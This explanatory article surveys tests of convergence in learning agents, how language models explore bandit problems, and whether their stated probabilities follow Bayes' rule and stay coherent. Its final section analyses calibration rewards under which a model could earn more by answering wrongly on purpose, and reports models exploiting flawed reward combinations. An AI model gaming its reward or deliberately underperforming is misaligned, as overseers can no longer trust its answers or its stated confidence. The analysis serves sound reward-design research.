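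The other definition concerns performance. The tester compares the agent's expected future performance each time it returns to the same internal state. Abel and colleagues call the largest difference the distortion. Performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. If the distortion is zero, the agent's expected performance changes only when its internal state does.

A bandit agent that settles on fixed choice probabilities provably needs only one internal state and has zero distortion. But when the machines never change, even an agent that is still learning has zero distortion from the first trial. Its internal state determines how it will respond to whatever happens next, so its expected payoff is the same whenever it returns to that state. The performance definition therefore can't show whether learning has ended in a bandit problem of this kind.

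Distortion is more informative when the internal state leaves out something that affects the payoffs. In another of their examples, a Q-learner uses the same estimates for two situations, one with a payoff of −1 and the other with a payoff of +1. It can be in the same internal state in either situation, so its distortion never falls to zero.

The two kinds of convergence can happen at different times. An agent that always takes the same action has converged in behaviour from the start, but if its environment pays 0 for ten steps and 1 afterwards, its performance converges only at step ten. If the payoff is always 0, an agent that changes its actions for ten steps and then repeats one converges in performance first. (The published proof swaps the labels of the two convergence times, but the examples still establish the result.)

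Neither definition mentions the best option, so an agent can meet both without following the prescribed rule or even settling on one option. For example, an agent that repeats its last choice after a payout and switches machines after a play that pays nothing always needs exactly two states and has zero distortion. Both definitions therefore count it as converged from the first trial, although it never stops switching. It leaves A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4, so it plays B on 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 64% of trials and earns 0.49 per play, compared with 0.6 if it always played B.

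A limit on internal states also makes it harder to reach the correct values. The usual guarantee for Q-learning requires a learning rate that keeps shrinking, but an agent with finitely many states can store only finitely many learning rates. Its estimates keep fluctuating if the rate stops at a small positive value, and they keep whatever error they had if the rate drops to zero. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can have this guarantee.

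They also leave open how to estimate the two quantities for a real agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) comes close to measuring the behavioural quantity by building small state machines from records of what agents did. For one software-engineering agent, 240 of 1,600 records were enough for a nearly perfect fit, but the number of states kept growing, reaching 25, as rare patterns appeared. A count based on limited records is therefore likely to be too low.

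Some later work questions whether a learner should converge at all. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual focus on optimal policies doesn't suit agents meant to keep learning. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the habit of treating learning as finding a solution and then stopping, and recommend studying it as continual adaptation.

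A related definition, also from Abel and collaborators, describes an agent as switching between fixed "base" behaviours. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, the agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of these permanently. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed agents, points out that whether an agent counts as still learning depends on which behaviours and learning rule the tester chooses. For example, the agent that switches after every blank never stops learning if the base behaviours are "always A" and "always B", but if its switching rule is itself a base behaviour, it has nothing left to learn even at the start.

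A more practical test is to compare the agent with a frozen copy of itself. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, measure how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction error, relative to a copy that has stopped learning. A tester can make the same comparison with rewards by freezing copies at many moments. Copies of the switching agent would play B forever in 64% of cases and A forever in the rest. They would earn 0.49 per play on average, the same as the original, so the agent gains nothing from its constant changes.

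## Neural networks and language models as learners

Freezing a simple agent's value estimates stops it learning, but a neural network with a memory can keep learning after a tester freezes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because earlier outcomes in an episode can still change its later choices. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can use the contents of its prompt in the same way. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) calls this in-context learning, in which the model solves a problem from a description and data in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

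Learning during training and learning within an episode or conversation need separate tests. Training takes thousands or millions of examples and has lasting effects, while learning within an episode may take only a few observations and its effects disappear when the episode ends. A training process that does not follow Bayes' rule can still produce a network that revises its predictions within an episode almost exactly as the rule requires.

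### Why training on many tasks favours Bayes' rule

Suppose a researcher trains a network on many short episodes, each with a different slot machine. Half of the machines pay out on 80% of plays and half on 20%, and the researcher doesn't tell the network which kind it has. Before each play, the network outputs a probability of a payout, and after the play it receives the quadratic penalty.

Half of all episodes begin with a payout, and 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34% begin with two. A second payout therefore follows the first 0.34/0.5 = 68% of the time, and the network minimises its average penalty by stating 0.68 after the first. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. After one payout the machine is good with probability 0.8, so the chance of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The network needs no explicit prior, because the proportions of the training mix serve as one.

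The argument also applies to reward. The Bayes-optimal policy for a given prior has the highest average return over tasks drawn from that prior, so training a network to maximise its average return on those tasks pushes it towards that policy, including the right amount of exploration. The network reaches this policy only if it has enough memory and training finds the best weights.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-option bandit problems whose exact solutions they could calculate. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten small networks per task, which ended up behaving almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Networks that differed early in training ended up behaving alike.

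Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent predicting coin flips needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may be in a different state after each. They could translate the networks' states into Bayesian ones and still reproduce the right outputs, but the reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because several network states corresponded to a single Bayesian one.

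Later tests used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared small transformers with exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks that they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), which discusses this work, a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in such tasks, but this does not make the training process itself Bayesian.

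A network can closely match Bayes' rule on its training mix and still predict badly elsewhere. Suppose a network has learned the slot-machine mix perfectly and is then given a machine that pays on half of all plays. If it keeps applying Bayes' rule to the two kinds of machine it knows, then after 100 plays there is a 92% chance that it puts the probability of a payout on the next play at 76% or more, or at 24% or less. It fails in the same way as any Bayesian whose hypotheses leave out the truth. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) argues more generally that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", and proposes training methods that make agents respond to their own lack of knowledge.

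A language model trains mostly on text, and nobody has written down the prior that its training mix implies. The argument gives some reason to expect the model's predictions of text to be approximately Bayesian, but much less reason to expect it to choose well on a particular bandit problem described in a prompt.

### Settling too soon on bandit problems

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024, on 64 bandit problems with ten buttons. Each model made 50 choices per problem and could reason in writing before each one. On average, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

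The smallest model also tended to copy actions that appeared many times in its prompt, choosing the repeated action up to 96% of the time regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it strongly favoured the best option it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to calculate upper confidence bounds, which are estimates of each option's value plus a bonus for rarely tried options, and to act on them. It identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. Even then, it chose the best option among those it had tried (58%) more often than the one it had calculated to be right (21%). When the researchers made sure it tried every option once at the start, it came close to matching the upper-confidence-bound method, so it could use evidence well but had not been collecting enough.

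Leaving options untried is not always a mistake, however. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had lower regret after 50 steps than the upper-confidence-bound method, which must use 20 steps to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short test. The result also means that the share of options tried is a poor standard when few plays remain.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that letting a model reason at length increased deliberate exploration and reduced regret. With fixed payoffs, some of these reasoning models explored much as people do, but when the payoffs kept changing, they showed almost no deliberate exploration. However, *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat language models on all its interactive tasks. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had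 to find the highest point of a landscape but often spent most of its budget around a lower peak.

An option's name can affect a learner's choices more than its payoff does. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The labels were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were in the right order in some runs and had the top and bottom labels swapped in others. The table gives regret, scaled so that always choosing the best option scores 0, choosing at random scores 0.5, and always choosing the worst scores 1. Each figure comes from ten runs.

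| Model | Random labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The upper-confidence-bound method, which does not use labels, scored 0.15. When the task was to recommend clothes, OLMo scored 1.00 with swapped labels, so it chose the worst option almost every time.

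Austin and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a departure from the norm, which is too strict because a label is evidence. An agent that reasonably trusts the word "Highest" and receives 25 should expect even less from the other two options. Some of the regret therefore reflects a prior that the experiment made false. A reasonable prior can also explain their finding that models explored much more when the payoffs were −25, −50 and −75, since an agent that expects payoffs near zero will be disappointed by −25 and satisfied with 75. But trying each of the other two options once would sacrifice little reward in a long game, and it would have exposed the swapped labels immediately.

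These studies mostly tested small or lightweight models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

### The martingale test

Choices in bandit tasks depend on both an agent's beliefs and how it explores. To test belief updating alone, researchers can check whether the agent's expected next belief equals its current one, as a Bayesian's does. This is called the martingale property.

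Take the slot machine again after one payout, when the agent's probability that it is good is 0.8. The agent expects another payout with probability 0.68, which would raise its belief to 0.941, and a blank with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.5. Its expected next belief is

0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80.

Suppose another agent overreacts to payouts and would move to 0.97 instead. Its expected next belief is 0.82, so we can predict before any new evidence arrives that its belief will rise on average. This predictable drift violates Bayes' rule.

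The calculation has to use the agent's own probabilities. If the machine really is good, it pays on 80% of plays, and ordinary learning raises the first agent's expected next belief to 0.8 × 0.941 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) built a test for language models on this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They illustrate it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Given these results, a model generates the missing ones, adding each to its prompt before generating the next. Averaged over many repetitions, its prediction for the last patient should equal its prediction for the 51st. If the two differ, the model's predictions have shifted based only on data it generated itself.

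The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. When given 50 coin flips and made to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian. GPT-4 was the main exception. More models drifted out of that range when they generated 100 flips. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model whose results were shown clearly failed, except GPT-3.5.

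Drift over long sequences may come from occasional lapses rather than from consistent use of a wrong rule. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short and removed outliers for this reason.

An agent can also pass the test without learning. One that always states 0.68 never drifts, because it behaves like a Bayesian who was certain of that payout rate from the start. Falck and colleagues therefore also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more flips, and found that for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. In a different task, Qiu, Sha and colleagues found that Gemma 2's performance did not improve as it received more information about a user (*Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference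 States?*, 2024).

### Whether stated probabilities fit together

A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other even without new evidence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events systematically broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors.

Later models rarely make the simplest mistakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether models rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%.

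Models still give incoherent probabilities on harder tests. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models from 2026 on the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and gives a 0.7 probability that the source is careful. It gives a claim from this source a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The probability of the claim must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the model is incoherent if it answers 0.70 when asked directly.

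Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The gap between 0.70 and 0.78 is 0.42. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

He also asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" in place of "What is the probability that". If the gap changes sign between wordings, the answers are unstable but may be coherent on average. If it keeps the same sign, rewording can't explain it. The "persistent gap" in the table estimates the part of the gap that remains across wordings, and it can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large gaps.

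| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average. Their answers were still three to four times further from the truth than from their own calculations, so coherence is again weak evidence of accuracy. Within each model, though, answers that were further from the model's own calculations tended to have larger errors. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can therefore use this gap to find unreliable answers. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

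On the synthetic problems, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055 when the question supplied every number. The gaps were largest when a claim depended on several linked facts and the evidence was given only in words, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

### The objection from wording and format

A language model may have no single probability for a tester to measure. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives several reasons. The probability a model assigns to the first piece of an answer need not match the answer it would write out. Its probability can be split among different wordings of the same answer, and an option's label can raise its probability regardless of the option's content. Two testers using different methods could therefore find different departures from the rules in the same model. The bandit results support this, since written reasoning and new labels changed the models'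 choices a great deal.

Potash partly answers this objection by using three wordings. For four of the seven models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku), the persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, so averaging over wordings would not remove it. But the estimates use only 83 cases per model. Potash attributes GLM's average gap mostly to instability and Gemini's, which is the same size, to real inconsistency, but the confidence intervals for their persistent gaps overlap. The models also had to answer all three wordings with a number between 0 and 1, so the results don't show whether probabilities read from inside the model would be equally incoherent.

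Sensitivity to wording can itself violate the rules of probability. If a model gives the same event a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.5 in another, and bets at both probabilities, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. This argument applies only when the two wordings carry the same information, and the labels "Highest" and "f4tjo5" do not.

A tester can also avoid much of the problem by comparing two models under identical prompts. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does this for models that learn from a Bayesian teacher. It keeps the episodes, student model and evaluation fixed and changes only the teacher, so differences between students come from the teacher or from chance variation in training.

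### Training on decision tasks

Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model by reinforcement learning on bandit problems, in which it chose among buttons and received the payoffs as rewards. Its regret fell, and the share of buttons it tried rose by 12%. Adding a bonus of 1 each time it tried a new button raised that share from 50% to 70%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems with five options and 50 steps. Some models learned from worked examples of the upper-confidence-bound method. Others learned by reinforcement, with a reward either for payoffs or for making the same choice as that method. The table shows how the larger model, with 7 billion weights, performed on 64 new problems of 300 steps each. The last column gives the number of problems on which an agent never chose the best option after step 150.

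| Agent | Average payoff | Best option chosen | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 |
| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81% | 4 |
| Rewarded for payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 3 |
| Rewarded for matching the method | 1.05 | 86% | 6 |
| Upper-confidence-bound method | 1.04 | 81% | 3 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 16 |

Training closed the gap in average payoff, but the trained models sometimes gave up on the best option, which the untrained model never did. The difference between six such cases and the method's three could easily be chance. The written reasoning of the model that learned to match the method is better evidence. The method's bonus for an option contains the logarithm of the total number of plays, so it grows while the agent neglects that option. The model replaced this total with one plus the number of times it had tried that option. For an option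 tried twice, with the bonus scaled as in the teacher's version, the original formula gives 0.70 at step 50 and 0.84 at step 300, while the model's formula gives 0.37 until the agent tries the option again.

Chen and colleagues describe this as short-sighted, though it may also be a reasonable response to the training mix. Even an agent following the best possible policy for 50 steps will sometimes abandon the best option after bad luck. Doing so does more harm over 300 steps, a length the models were never trained on.

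A model trained on worked examples with payoffs of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when given negative payoffs, which were new to it, and then often didn't use its own calculations. The model rewarded for matching the method did better.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In their flight task, a user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The model recommends a flight each time, using the user's earlier choices to infer how much they care about departure time, duration, stops and price. The Bayesian program keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

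In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the resulting versions of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the Bayesian program at close to the chance rate of one third. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the program's recommendations raised it to 84%.

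This measure favours the second model because it scores both models on agreement with the Bayesian program, which the second was trained to imitate, while the first was trained on users' true choices. Suppose flight A is worth 1 to one type of user and 0 to another, flight B is worth 0.9 and 0.8, and the user is of the first type with probability 0.6. A model trained on true choices should learn to pick A, because it is more likely to be the user's favourite. The Bayesian program recommends B, because its expected utility is 0.86 and A's is 0.6. The first model would therefore sometimes disagree with the program even after perfect training.

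When the model trained on the program's answers was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, and these were closer to the correct beliefs in the model trained on the program's answers. The other model's beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use. Copying beliefs into it from the better model improved its recommendations, but not to the better model's level. It was therefore worse both at inferring beliefs about the user and at using them to make recommendations.

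### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), have the model state a probability q that its answer is correct, and use the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

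Some proper scores lack this second property. If a logarithmic score replaces the quadratic one, an honest model's average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. The model therefore gets a higher average reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

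*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the quadratic score's advantage to its being bounded. The weight of the penalty also matters. If it were doubled, the average reward would be 2p² − p, which is negative for any p below one half, and a model could again earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score safely because it rewards only the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models exploiting flawed combinations of the two rewards on real datasets.

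Calibration rewards score each answer separately, so they penalise contradictory answers only for their individual errors. The research organisation LawZero proposes penalising the contradictions directly. According to Potash, its training objective adds a penalty when a model's probabilities for different explanations of the same data are inconsistent.
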